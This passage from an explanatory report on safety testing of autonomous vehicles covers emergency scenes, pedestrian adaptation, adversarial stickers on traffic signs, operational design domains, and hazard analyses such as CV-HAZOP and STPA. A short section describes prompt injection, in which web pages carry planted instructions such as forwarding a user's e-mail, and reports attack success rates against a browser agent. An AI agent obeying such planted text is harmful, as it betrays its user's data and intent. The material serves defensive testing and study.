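In its letter, NHTSA called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning a weakness without a broken part. It also rejected the idea that these scenes are rare "edge cases". The agency did not publish a count of incidents or of the emergency scenes that driverless cars passed without trouble, so the letter can't be used to compare the cars with human drivers. But it makes it hard for a developer to argue that work on emergency scenes can wait until work on ordinary driving is finished.

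A self-driving car's usual fallback is to stop and wait for remote help. This protects its passengers in most situations, but a car stopped in front of a fire station, or in the only clear lane beside a crash, is a hazard because it can block emergency vehicles. Developers therefore have to test where the car stops and how quickly somebody can move it, and firefighters may judge both differently than the car's designers do.

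NHTSA has begun developing national standards for the competence of automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, these must meet US vehicle-safety law's strict requirements for objectivity. An objective test has to be repeatable, which probably means using a standard officer who makes standard gestures. That could make the test as narrow as one using the standard mannequin, since real officers improvise, carry torches, and point at one driver while looking at another.

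### Adaptation: learning that the car will stop

A pedestrian who has often seen driverless cars stop for people may start crossing when they would once have waited. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do.

In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball compares a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing to players in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants to go first, but a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more. Pedestrians usually give way, even where the law gives them priority, because the driver might be drunk or inattentive. If the vehicle is driven by a machine that reliably stops, the pedestrian can safely insist on going first.

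A simplified calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Let *g* be what the pedestrian gains by crossing now instead of waiting, *L* the harm of a collision, and *q* the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*)*g* > *qL*, or equivalently *q* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

A pedestrian who considers a collision a million times as bad as a short wait should cross only when *q* is below about one in a million. An ordinary driver is not that dependable, but a driverless car in good conditions might be, or the pedestrian might come to believe that it is.

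The conclusion depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive notes in its account of the paper. Suppose nine cars in ten never fail to stop, and the human driver of the tenth fails once in a thousand encounters. A pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart faces a risk of one in 10,000, which is still a hundred times too high by the standard above. Mixed traffic should therefore delay the change. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so people may adapt to them long before most cars are driverless.

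Millard-Ball saw benefits as well as drawbacks in this outcome. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, the model suggests that driverless cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, but that people may be slower to adopt the cars because passengers will not enjoy having pedestrians constantly step in front of them. This gives makers a reason to program their cars to yield less readily, and pedestrians would then have to relearn how the cars behave.

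The safety problem arises when people learn a rule that holds only most of the time. Millard-Ball assumes that the car has enough distance to brake. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 15 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts its braking force by a little over 40%, it needs about 21 metres. A pedestrian who has learned from the car's behaviour in dry weather that it will stop from 18 metres away could step out at that distance in the rain and be hit.

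Field evidence for adaptation is thin. The best-known street experiment on pedestrians and apparently driverless cars predates Millard-Ball's paper. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed how 67 people responded at a crossing and a traffic circle. People generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to walk. Hardly any of them could have learned by then what such a car would do, so the experiment could not show whether people adapt. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to watch the same streets for months and compare how closely people step in front of driverless and ordinary cars.

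### Deliberate interference: blocked robots and altered signs

Some pedestrians step in front of a self-driving car because they want to cross and know it will stop, but other people want the machine to fail or are curious to see whether it will. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro et al., 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's path. Some insulted it, and some kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model to predict when this was likely and had the robot move away beforehand, which reduced the abuse. A developer who tested the robot only with cooperative adults would have had no reason to add this function.

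People can also interfere with a system from a distance. Researchers have known for years that carefully designed stickers can cause a model to miss a traffic sign or detect one that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested how well such attacks carry over from laboratory models to cars that people can buy.

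Researchers designed stickers to hide road signs from cars' recognition systems, using three published methods and two publicly available models. They drove four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one, which gave 30 combinations of method, model, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

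The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred their attacks between models. The laboratory results therefore greatly overstated the danger to these four cars as a group. But one of the two successful methods had worked less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so that result understated the danger to the vulnerable car.

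Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it had disappeared, which may help explain the low rate. When the researchers showed a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, these cars still responded as if it were there. A false sign therefore has to fool such a car only once, while a sticker meant to hide a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise recognise it.

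The difference can be large. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment will hide it at all ten in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of drives. A false sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment will fool it at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of drives. The sticker looks much the same from one moment to the next, so real moments are not independent and the actual difference may be smaller. But testers who average over individual camera pictures will misjudge both kinds of attack.

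Memory doesn't fully explain the results, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the public ones probably matter at least as much. The cars offered driver assistance, and the researchers judged success by the sign shown to the driver, so the study doesn't show how a driverless car with maps and other sensors would respond. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems high, because it counts every car sold by the brands involved, although they tested only one model from each.

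A system's average score under randomly chosen conditions is also a poor predictor of how it will perform against an attacker who looks for its weakest point. If rain defeats a car's sign recognition in one drive out of 10,000, a driver will rarely encounter the failure. But somebody who finds a sticker that defeats it can put that sticker on a sign at a busy junction, and every car of that model may fail there.

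### Why people are harder to test than weather

A developer who records a rainstorm can use the recording to test next year's driving software, because the rain would have fallen in practically the same way whatever the car did, apart from small effects such as spray from its own wheels. But a person nearby may behave very differently depending on what the car does, and a recording contains only their response to what the old software did.

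Suppose a car with the old software passed a crossing at 25 mph while a pedestrian waited at the kerb. When the new software is tested on a recording of that drive, it slows to 10 mph at the same place. A real pedestrian might take this as a signal to cross, but the recorded one keeps waiting. The car passes the test, but the test doesn't show what the car would do if the pedestrian started to cross just as it sped up again.

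Recordings can also make new software look more dangerous than it is. If the old software gave way to a pedestrian, the recording shows that pedestrian crossing. New software that keeps its speed will hit the recorded pedestrian, even though a real person might have seen the car coming and stayed on the kerb. An engineer can't tell from the recording whether the collision is a real fault.

Recorded data remain useful for testing whether a new model recognises a pedestrian, at least while the new model would have put the car in roughly the same position as the one that made the recording. They are much less useful for testing how the model responds to people with authority. If a car ignores an officer's signal, the officer will repeat it, shout or walk in front of the car, and a recording of a car that obeyed shows none of this.

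Developers can replace the recording with simulated people who react, but the result is only as good as the model of their reactions. They can also hire actors for a test track. An actor can play an officer quite convincingly and respond when the car makes a mistake. But the actor knows it is a test and that somebody has probably made sure the car will stop, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a tired commuter would do.

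None of these methods captures adaptation well, because adaptation takes time and depends on the release itself. Most pedestrians in a city have never encountered a fleet's cars before the fleet arrives, but after a year they may have encountered hundreds. They may then respond differently to a car that approaches in the same way at the same speed, which would mean that P(*h* | *a*) has changed. This resembles the concept drift that Zhou describes in sensor data, except that the system being tested helps cause the drift.

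### Text that strangers write for software agents

Software agents encounter non-users mostly through text. An agent that books travel or sorts e-mail reads web pages and messages written by people neither its user nor its developer knows. Some of these people may plant instructions in the text, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

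As with the traffic officer, the system has to decide whose instructions to follow, although the rule is easier to state here. An agent should not take orders from a stranger's web page. But it receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it has to let the page influence what it does. It should pass on a hotel page's request that guests telephone after 10 p.m., but refuse a request on that page to forward the user's e-mail. An agent that ignored all requests on web pages would be safe from such attacks but would not be very useful.

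Anthropic (2025) measured the risk in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which describes an early agent that operated a web browser. The company tested the agent on 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the agent acted without asking its user for approval. With safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% is only a rough measure of progress.

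In the later test, the attacker could try many variations and build on those that worked. This is closer to real use than a fixed list of attacks, which goes out of date for the same reason a recording of pedestrians does. Once developers block the listed attacks, people who want to mislead the agent write different ones. A stranger can easily put the same text on thousands of pages, so even a 1% success rate may make the attempt worthwhile.

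## Writing down the conditions the system is meant for

A tester's first task is to find out which conditions the system is meant for. If a driverless shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian in a snowstorm and its makers designed it for snow, the tester has found a defect in its perception. If they designed it only for dry weather, it should not have been driving, and the defect lies in whatever let it set out. Without a written statement of the intended conditions, nobody can tell these two cases apart.

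The conditions a system is meant for are called its operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that is better known as J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Examples include geography, time of day and the characteristics of the road and traffic. J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD has no limits. The ODD matters most at Levels 3 and 4, where a system does all the driving but only under certain conditions.

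To write an operational design domain (ODD) that testers can use, engineers first list the relevant attributes of the setting, including the place, the physical conditions, and the people and traffic. They then set measurable limits for each attribute, estimate how often each combination of conditions will occur, and state how well the system must perform in each combination. SAE's definition covers only the list and the limits, so an ODD that meets it can include rainy nights without an estimate of how common they are.

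### Listing attributes and setting limits

"Town streets in good weather" is a poor operational design domain (ODD), because engineers can disagree about whether drizzle counts as good weather. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a tree of attributes to replace such phrases, with three branches. The first is scenery, meaning things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions and signs. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because its location is fixed, even though its state changes. The second is environmental conditions, which include weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. The third is moving things, both other road users and the vehicle itself.

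A vague ODD commits the maker to more conditions than a detailed one, because including a broad attribute also includes everything beneath it in the tree. If the ODD lists rainfall without a limit, it covers a cloudburst as well as drizzle. A maker whose car can handle only light rain must state that limit, for example as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Similarly, a maker who includes a zone, such as an industrial estate, includes everything inside it that the ODD does not explicitly exclude.

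Limits can also depend on one another. In an example from ISO, a car may travel at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. If rain starts while the car is doing 70, the car is outside its ODD until it slows to 40, so a tester has to examine the transition as well as steady driving in each condition. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. At 40 km/h a car covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, and it may need to find somewhere safe to stop. ISO recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not switch on.

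An ODD describes people in much less detail than it describes rain. ISO distinguishes an ODD from a scenario, which adds how people and vehicles behave. For example, an ODD may include junctions with pedestrians, and a scenario may have a pedestrian step out from behind a van. Much of the difficulty with non-users comes from their behaviour, such as an officer's hand signals or the boldness of pedestrians who have learned that the car will stop. If an ODD includes city streets, the maker is committed to handling police officers, but the ODD doesn't specify what those officers might do.

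Customers can write down conditions as well. A city council that wants a shuttle service can describe when and where the shuttles should run and compare that description with the maker's ODD. ISO calls the conditions at the place of deployment the target operational domain. If the council wants service all winter and the maker has excluded snow, somebody has to improve the shuttles or plan for days without them. ISO is not quite consistent about which description should be wider. In the same clause, it remarks that the target domain often goes beyond the ODD and that the ODD can generally be expected to cover all of the target domain. The first remark probably describes common practice, and the second probably describes what a buyer should ask for.

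### What the standards provide

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a list of attributes, PAS 1883, in 2020, and ISO drew on it for ISO 34503. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) supersedes the 2020 list and is a guide to applying the ISO standard. The scope statement in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* mentions detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

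A computer can't reliably check a test against a paragraph of English. To address this, ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released the first full version of OpenODD in April 2025. OpenODD is a data model with several machine-readable formats for describing an operational design domain (ODD). An engineer can write an ODD in a spreadsheet, for example, and convert it to a format that simulation software can read. Software can then check whether a proposed scenario falls inside the ODD.

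| Document | Latest edition | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | April 2021 | A definition of the ODD and the levels of automation | Which attributes to list and what limits to set |
| ISO 34503 | August 2023 | A tree of attributes and rules for writing limits | How to test the attributes and how the car should monitor them |
| BSI PAS 1883 | 2025 | Guidance and examples for ISO 34503, with extra attributes | Test procedures, monitoring requirements and the format of the ODD |
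| ASAM OpenODD | April 2025 | A data model and machine-readable formats | What limits to set |

A revision of SAE J3016 may be close. ISO lists the 2021 edition it published jointly with SAE, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as due for revision, and a UN group's topic list on GlobalAutoRegs already refers to "SAE J3016-2026". Makers should therefore record which edition their operational design domain (ODD) follows.

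The ODD is also becoming part of international regulation. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft that a UN working party had approved in January required makers to describe the ODD's geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. But it set no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Makers would still have to decide how well a car must detect pedestrians on a rainy night, and they also need to know how often such nights occur. ASAM's earlier concept paper for OpenODD lists measuring how often conditions occur among the purposes of a machine-readable ODD, though someone still has to collect the data.

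### Adding frequencies and required performance

Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO propose treating the test data as part of the requirements for a learned model. Developers would first write down the expected mix of conditions and then collect test pictures to match it, instead of holding back a random part of the pictures they already have. In their example, fine days make up 40% of the data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%.

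Each combination of conditions has a required performance. In the daytime the model has to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, and at night 85% of each. The reasoning is that developers may prioritise pedestrians on fine days and vehicles on rainy nights, because that is when each group is numerous.

The following table uses their mix of conditions with invented pedestrian detection rates. The last column shows a wetter mix, which a fleet might encounter in winter or after expanding to a rainier city.

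| Condition | Pedestrians detected | Expected mix | Wetter mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Fine night | 90% | 30% | 15% |
| Rainy day | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Rainy night | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Average detection rate | | 86% | 75.5% |

To find the average, multiply each detection rate by the share of its condition and add the results:

Expected mix: 0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.10 × 50 = 86

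Wetter mix: 0.20 × 95 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 = 75.5

The same model misses 140 pedestrians in every 1,000 in the expected mix and 245 in the wetter one. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the 86% average alone. A model that detected 86% of pedestrians in every condition would have the same average in the expected mix, but it would still miss only 140 in every 1,000 in the wetter one.

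The average also does not show that this model misses half the pedestrians on rainy nights. Those nights make up a tenth of the expected mix but account for more than a third of the misses. Developers who try to raise the average may neglect rainy nights, because raising fine-day detection from 95% to 97.5% improves the average by one point, as much as raising rainy-night detection from 50% to 60%. If the developers instead required at least 85% detection in every condition, the model would fail on rainy days and rainy nights whatever the mix.

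They could respond by excluding rainy nights from the ODD. The average over the remaining conditions would rise to 90%, even though the model would be no better. This may be a sensible decision, but a reader who sees only the new average could think the model had improved. The car would also need a safe way to stop driving when rain begins after dark.

The calculation assumes that each condition's share of pedestrians equals its percentage in the expected mix. If the percentages describe driving time, this is probably wrong, because fewer people walk on rainy nights. Suppose a car encounters four pedestrians an hour on fine days, two an hour on fine nights and rainy days, and one an hour on rainy nights. Rainy nights then account for less than 4% of pedestrians, and the average detection rate is 90% instead of 86%. To predict how many people the car will fail to detect, an engineer should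 use these shares of pedestrians. But someone who walks on a rainy night still has only a 50% chance of being detected.

The calculation also assumes that the rate for each condition stays the same when the mix changes. But each rate is itself an average and can hide differences within the condition. The 50% for rainy nights might combine 70% in light rain, where two thirds of the pedestrians appear, with 10% in heavy rain. If more of the rainy-night pictures showed heavy rain, the 50% would fall. Engineers can split the condition in two, but each split increases the number of combinations. Ten attributes with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

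It is hard to estimate reliably how often a system will encounter each condition. Weather station records can show the share of hours with rain, but more people may call a taxi when it rains, so a taxi fleet's share of rainy trips could be higher.

### How engineers define the operating context

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, examined how people in the car industry define the conditions a system is meant for. They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each. Seven worked for suppliers of car systems, four for carmakers, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the interviewees later joined a focus group and voted on the problems the researchers had identified.

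None of the 13 participants was entirely sure what "context definition" meant in automated driving. They agreed with SAE's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) but complained that there was no standard format for writing one. Carmakers, and even teams within the same carmaker, defined it differently, which confused suppliers. Nobody could say exactly what "in good weather conditions" meant. Engineers also made assumptions, such as that a measured quantity would change linearly, without recording them as assumptions, so people who later worked on the function could not tell them from facts.

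The interviewees also disagreed about where to begin. One described starting with the job the system should do, exploring the conditions in which that job takes place, and deriving the ODD from them. Another started with a small ODD, chose jobs that fitted it, and widened it gradually as the team learned what the system could do. Starting small makes sense for a system that could kill someone, but Heyn and colleagues found that teams unsure of the real context could build an overly cautious system or test for longer than necessary.

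Poddey and colleagues argue that the conditions that matter depend on the sensors and software. The developers who build a function know these best, but they have often had little part in describing its context, which is a serious weakness.

The study is small, and the focus group consisted of people who had already given their views, so it shows that these problems occur but not how common they are. It also predates ISO 34503, which fills part of the gap in standards and provides a way to replace "good weather" with numbers. But a standard can't ensure that a company records its assumptions or invites the right people to the meeting. Some of the confusion over terms also remains. Shakeri (2024) found earlier definitions ambiguous and proposed a formal one in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. In 2026 Andreas Richter, who manages work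 on ODDs at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, told an ASAM seminar that the industry is still not always clear about the terms, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

### What a written ODD misses

The people Heyn and colleagues interviewed knew of no standard way to show that an ODD was complete. ASAM's concept paper offers a partial answer, which is to measure completeness against a chosen list of attributes. An engineer can check that the ODD includes or excludes every attribute on the list, but this check can't show that the list itself contains everything that matters.

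Electric scooters are an example of a missing attribute. Engineers at Bosch (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody foresaw them, that many training datasets lack them, and that a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. That is better than not detecting the riders, but it could still cause a crash. A rider at 20 km/h covers about 11 metres in two seconds, while somebody walking covers about 3, so a car may try to pass without enough time if its prediction is based on walking speed. Engineers can add attributes to ISO's tree, but only after somebody notices that one is missing.

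An ODD can also contain limits that the car cannot check. ISO requires makers to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still within them, which is hard even for rain. A limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour is objective, but the rain sensor that controls a car's wipers registers drops on the windscreen, not the depth of water that would collect in an hour. The rate may also be the wrong quantity to measure, since drops on a camera's window can matter more than how hard it is raining, as at Cardington.

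If a car can't measure a condition directly, its maker can use a substitute, such as the weather information and maps that Waymo relied on after the San Antonio flood. The substitute will sometimes keep the car off a dry road or let it onto a flooded one, so testers have to check how well it matches the actual condition, as well as whether the car follows it.

Even a careful ODD is too coarse to specify what a camera will record. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a junction. A list of its lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users may be enough for planning software, but for software that interprets camera pictures, engineers would also have to describe the light, weather, colours and textures. If they tried to describe individual pixels, the possibilities would be practically infinite. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. Most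 of these look like random noise, but nobody can write a rule that separates all the realistic street scenes from the rest.

The IIHS tests with reflective clothing show why the missing detail matters. "An adult pedestrian at a crossing, at night, under 20 lux of street lighting" is a fairly precise description, but it covers both the mannequin in plain black, for which the Honda slowed down, and the one with reflective strips, for which it did not. An engineer could add clothing to the list of attributes, but would then have to consider the position and width of the strips.

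Data collected within the same ODD can also change as a camera ages, even if the street stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that developers should use the ODD to decide where and when to collect data, and let the finer details vary by chance. They suggest recording many situations on real roads, because a test track or computer-generated scene contains mostly the variation that somebody put there. This should capture details that vary often, such as the colour of coats, but it will not reliably capture rare ones. Developers also can't count how often a detail appears in their data if they have not thought of it.

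### Whether an incomplete ODD is still useful

ISO and ASAM both state that no practical ODD can cover everything a car may meet. They therefore call for clear boundaries and a fallback for when the car crosses one. The car might slow down, ask a human who is ready to drive to take over, or stop somewhere safe. ISO also says the car should predict that it will leave the ODD early enough to respond.

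Excluding a condition works well when the vehicle can sense it. If the makers of a shuttle exclude thick fog, they have to show only that the shuttle recognises thickening fog in time and can stop without causing a crash. This is a much smaller task than showing that it can drive safely through every kind of thick fog.

An operational design domain (ODD) helps less with conditions it doesn't mention. A car detects that it has left its ODD by comparing its surroundings with the limits listed there. If an electric scooter appears on a dry road in daylight, every listed attribute may be within its limits, so the car detects no exit. The same is true of a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, whom the ODD plainly includes. Developers therefore need to look for dangerous conditions before release, and to monitor the car for unfamiliar inputs and unexpected failures afterwards.

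The fallback also interrupts service, and how much depends on how often the system leaves its ODD. The Thai clinics could have reduced the number of rejected eye photographs by darkening more rooms, but a shuttle operator can't control heavy rain. If heavy rain falls during 10% of service hours and the ODD excludes it, passengers will lose at least a tenth of the service. A council can decide whether to accept that loss before it signs a contract, but only if somebody has estimated how often heavy rain falls.

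## Finding dangerous conditions before they occur

The makers of a driverless car can exclude a dangerous condition, such as heavy rain, from its operational design domain only if they have recognised the danger. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, gives two examples of conditions that could go unrecognised. A guardrail can cast strips of light onto the road that look like lane markings, and water on the road in a tunnel can look as if the surface has collapsed. Engineers can look for such conditions by analysing the system and its surroundings to work out what might go wrong, or by searching driving records for moments when something did go wrong.

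### From triggering condition to harm

The main standard for this work is ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (ISO, 2022). This means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits in performance. A separate standard covers cyberattacks.

A triggering condition leads to harm through a chain of events. Khan and Vijay, in *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car that reads speed-limit signs and slows down to obey them. It is travelling at 100 km/h, with another car close behind, when it passes a billboard showing a number of lives saved. In ISO's terms, the chain would run as follows:

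1. The number on the billboard is the triggering condition.
2. It exposes a functional insufficiency, because the software cannot reliably tell such a number from a speed limit.
3. The software reports a false limit.
4. The car slows down sharply for no good reason, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. Because another car is close behind, this becomes a hazardous event.
6. If neither driver reacts in time, the cars collide.

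Engineers can break the chain at several points. Khan and Vijay have the car compare the number with the limit stored in a detailed map and, if the two differ, alert the driver to take control of the speed. This works for the billboard if the car has a driver, but not in a robotaxi. A temporary limit at roadworks will also differ from the map, so engineers need to test the new function with a real sign as well as a false one.

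ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can set off the unsafe behaviour. An analysis therefore produces a list of candidates, and engineers need tests to find out which of them can set off that behaviour.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

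| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crossing in daylight, for whom the car has stopped in every test |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A flooded lane, after Waymo's car had driven into one and before the company had a remedy |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Reflective strips on black clothing, for a carmaker that has never tested them and whose car does not brake for them |
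| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A new kind of street furniture that the car happens to handle correctly |

The same scenario can belong to different areas for different cars, or for two versions of one car. Zhu describes a car that gets its information about traffic signs from a map. Stickers on the signs cannot confuse it, so its developers don't need to test for them. If the next release also reads signs with a camera, the stickers become a potential triggering condition and the developers have to repeat that part of the analysis.

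Developers can deal with Area 2 by testing each scenario and changing the system or restricting its use. Area 3 is harder, because nobody can write a test for a scenario they don't know about. Khan and Vijay mention systematic analysis and dedicated experiments as ways to explore it. ISO's clause on unknown scenarios calls for an evaluation of the remaining risk, supported by validation results, rather than a list of the scenarios. For example, developers might use traffic statistics to decide how many accidents per kilometre would be acceptable, then set a target number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. To work out how many hours they need, they have to estimate statistically what they haven't yet seen.

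The 2022 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is still current. It replaced a preliminary version from 2019, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what to do after release. ISO began a revision in October 2025, but according to the project record, it was still at the working-draft stage in July 2026. A new edition is probably at least a year away.

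### CV-HAZOP: searching with guide words

Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, to find out how a plant might fail. They apply short guide words to each part of the plant. For a pipe, "no", "more" and "reverse" prompt them to ask what would happen if the flow stopped, increased or went backwards.

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed information from a light source through the air to objects, then to the camera and the software, and looked for anything that could destroy or distort it. They divided this path into seven places and described them with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air or the texture of an object. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Nine experts spent a year on the analysis, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.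 The analysis produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. Kuwajima and colleagues report that the catalogue had grown to 1,469 entries by 2019.

For example, "no" applied to an object's texture suggests a blank wall. Software that estimates distance by matching points between images from two cameras will find nothing on it to match. "Close" applied to reflectance suggests a mirror near the camera, which may lead the software to treat the reflected scene as real. "Spatial periodic" applied to the positions of objects suggests a row of identical posts, where the software may match a point on one post to a point on another.

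The catalogue can also show what a set of test pictures lacks. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries were relevant to two-camera vision and could be checked in existing pictures. They then looked for these hazards in three popular datasets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76 of them, or 26%. Two collections of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57. Many effects of the air, the sensor and interacting light sources were missing from all three, so a high score on these datasets would be little evidence of how well a system handles fog.

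Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards were difficult by outlining them in the pictures and running six algorithms. Error rates inside the outlines were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole pictures. The KITTI results are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances worked poorly on some of the same surfaces. It provided distances for only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines.

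### A worked example: the traffic officer

Testers can also apply guide words to a person's signals. Suppose an officer at a junction raises a hand to stop a driverless car, lets the cross traffic through and then waves the car on. The car should wait and then go. The table below applies ten CV-HAZOP guide words to this exchange.

| Guide word | What might happen | What the car might do wrong | Concrete test |
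|---|---|---|---|
| No | The officer directs the other lanes and gives this one no signal | Enter at the next gap | The officer ignores the car's lane for a minute while gaps appear in the cross traffic |
| More | The officer raises the hand higher than usual | Nothing obvious | None |
| Less | The officer lifts only two fingers | Miss the signal | None yet |
| As well as | A bystander waves the car on while the officer holds it | Obey the bystander | An actor stands closer to the car than the officer and waves |
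| Part of | A bus hides the officer after the signal to stop | Treat the order as over | A bus hides the officer for 2, 10 or 30 seconds; the officer stays, leaves or waves the car on meanwhile |
| Reverse | The officer waves the car through a red light | Stay and block the junction | The officer waves the car on at red, then holds it at green |
| Other than | Someone in a reflective vest raises a hand to hail a taxi | Stop in the junction | An actor in a vest does this at the kerb |
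| Where else | The officer waves on the car in the next lane | Move off as well | The officer points at the next lane from several positions |
| Late | The officer raises a hand just after the car has started | Keep going | The hand goes up when the car has moved 1, 3 or 5 metres |
| Spatial periodic | No sensible meaning | – | None |

Seven of the ten rows lead to a test that a team could stage with actors on a closed track. The "More" row does not, because the car should respond to a higher hand the same way it responds to an ordinary one. The "Less" row identifies a real problem, but nobody can say how the car should respond to two raised fingers until somebody has recorded how officers signal in practice, so that row leads to a request for this data.

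Each of the seven usable rows still needs an agreed correct response. For example, somebody has to decide how long the car should wait for a hidden officer before it asks a remote employee for help. The conditions in these rows can also occur together, as when a bystander waves while the bus hides the officer. Seven rows give 21 pairs, so the team will soon have to choose among them.

According to Claims Journal, a collision in which something briefly hid an officer from the car led to Waymo's November 2026 recall over hand signals. The "part of" row resembles that collision, but the resemblance is weak evidence for the method, because anyone who has heard of the collision would think of the row. It doesn't show whether a team would have written the row beforehand.

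### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the system's decisions. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask when each command would be unsafe. A controller might omit a necessary command, give one that is dangerous in the circumstances, give a safe one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or too late.

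One command for the car at the junction is to hold the brakes, and releasing them too soon would be unsafe. Zhu describes an extension of STPA by Khastgir and colleagues that traces such an error back to the incorrect information the controller acted on, the reason it had that information and what could have caused this. Here, the planning software might have registered that the order to stop had ended because the perception software stopped reporting an officer when a bus blocked the view.

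This leads to the same test as the "part of" row, but the last question has other answers too. Low sun might hide the officer, or the officer might bend down to speak to another driver. STPA is good at finding several causes of one dangerous decision, and guide words at finding the different ways one signal can go wrong.

STPA also covers cases where every sensor works perfectly. Suppose the car correctly identifies the officer, but a remote employee who can't see the officer on the screen tells it to proceed. The car now has two conflicting orders, and a search limited to the camera and its software would miss this conflict. Zhu observes that most published methods for finding difficult conditions focus on individual components, especially perception, and suggests this is because perception directly links the system to its surroundings.

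Zhu's own method also starts from the car's behaviour. Experts go through a driving scene phase by phase, identify manoeuvres that would be dangerous in each one, and then ask what in the surroundings could lead the car to make them.

### ISO 34502: comparison with a careful driver

ISO 34502, another standard from 2022, sorts the causes of dangerous conditions into three groups. Perception disturbances, such as glare, affect what the car senses. Traffic disturbances come from other road users, such as a driver who cuts in. Vehicle-control disturbances, such as a crosswind or ice, affect how the car moves. Under the standard, a car should avoid any reasonably foreseeable collision that a careful and competent human driver could have prevented.

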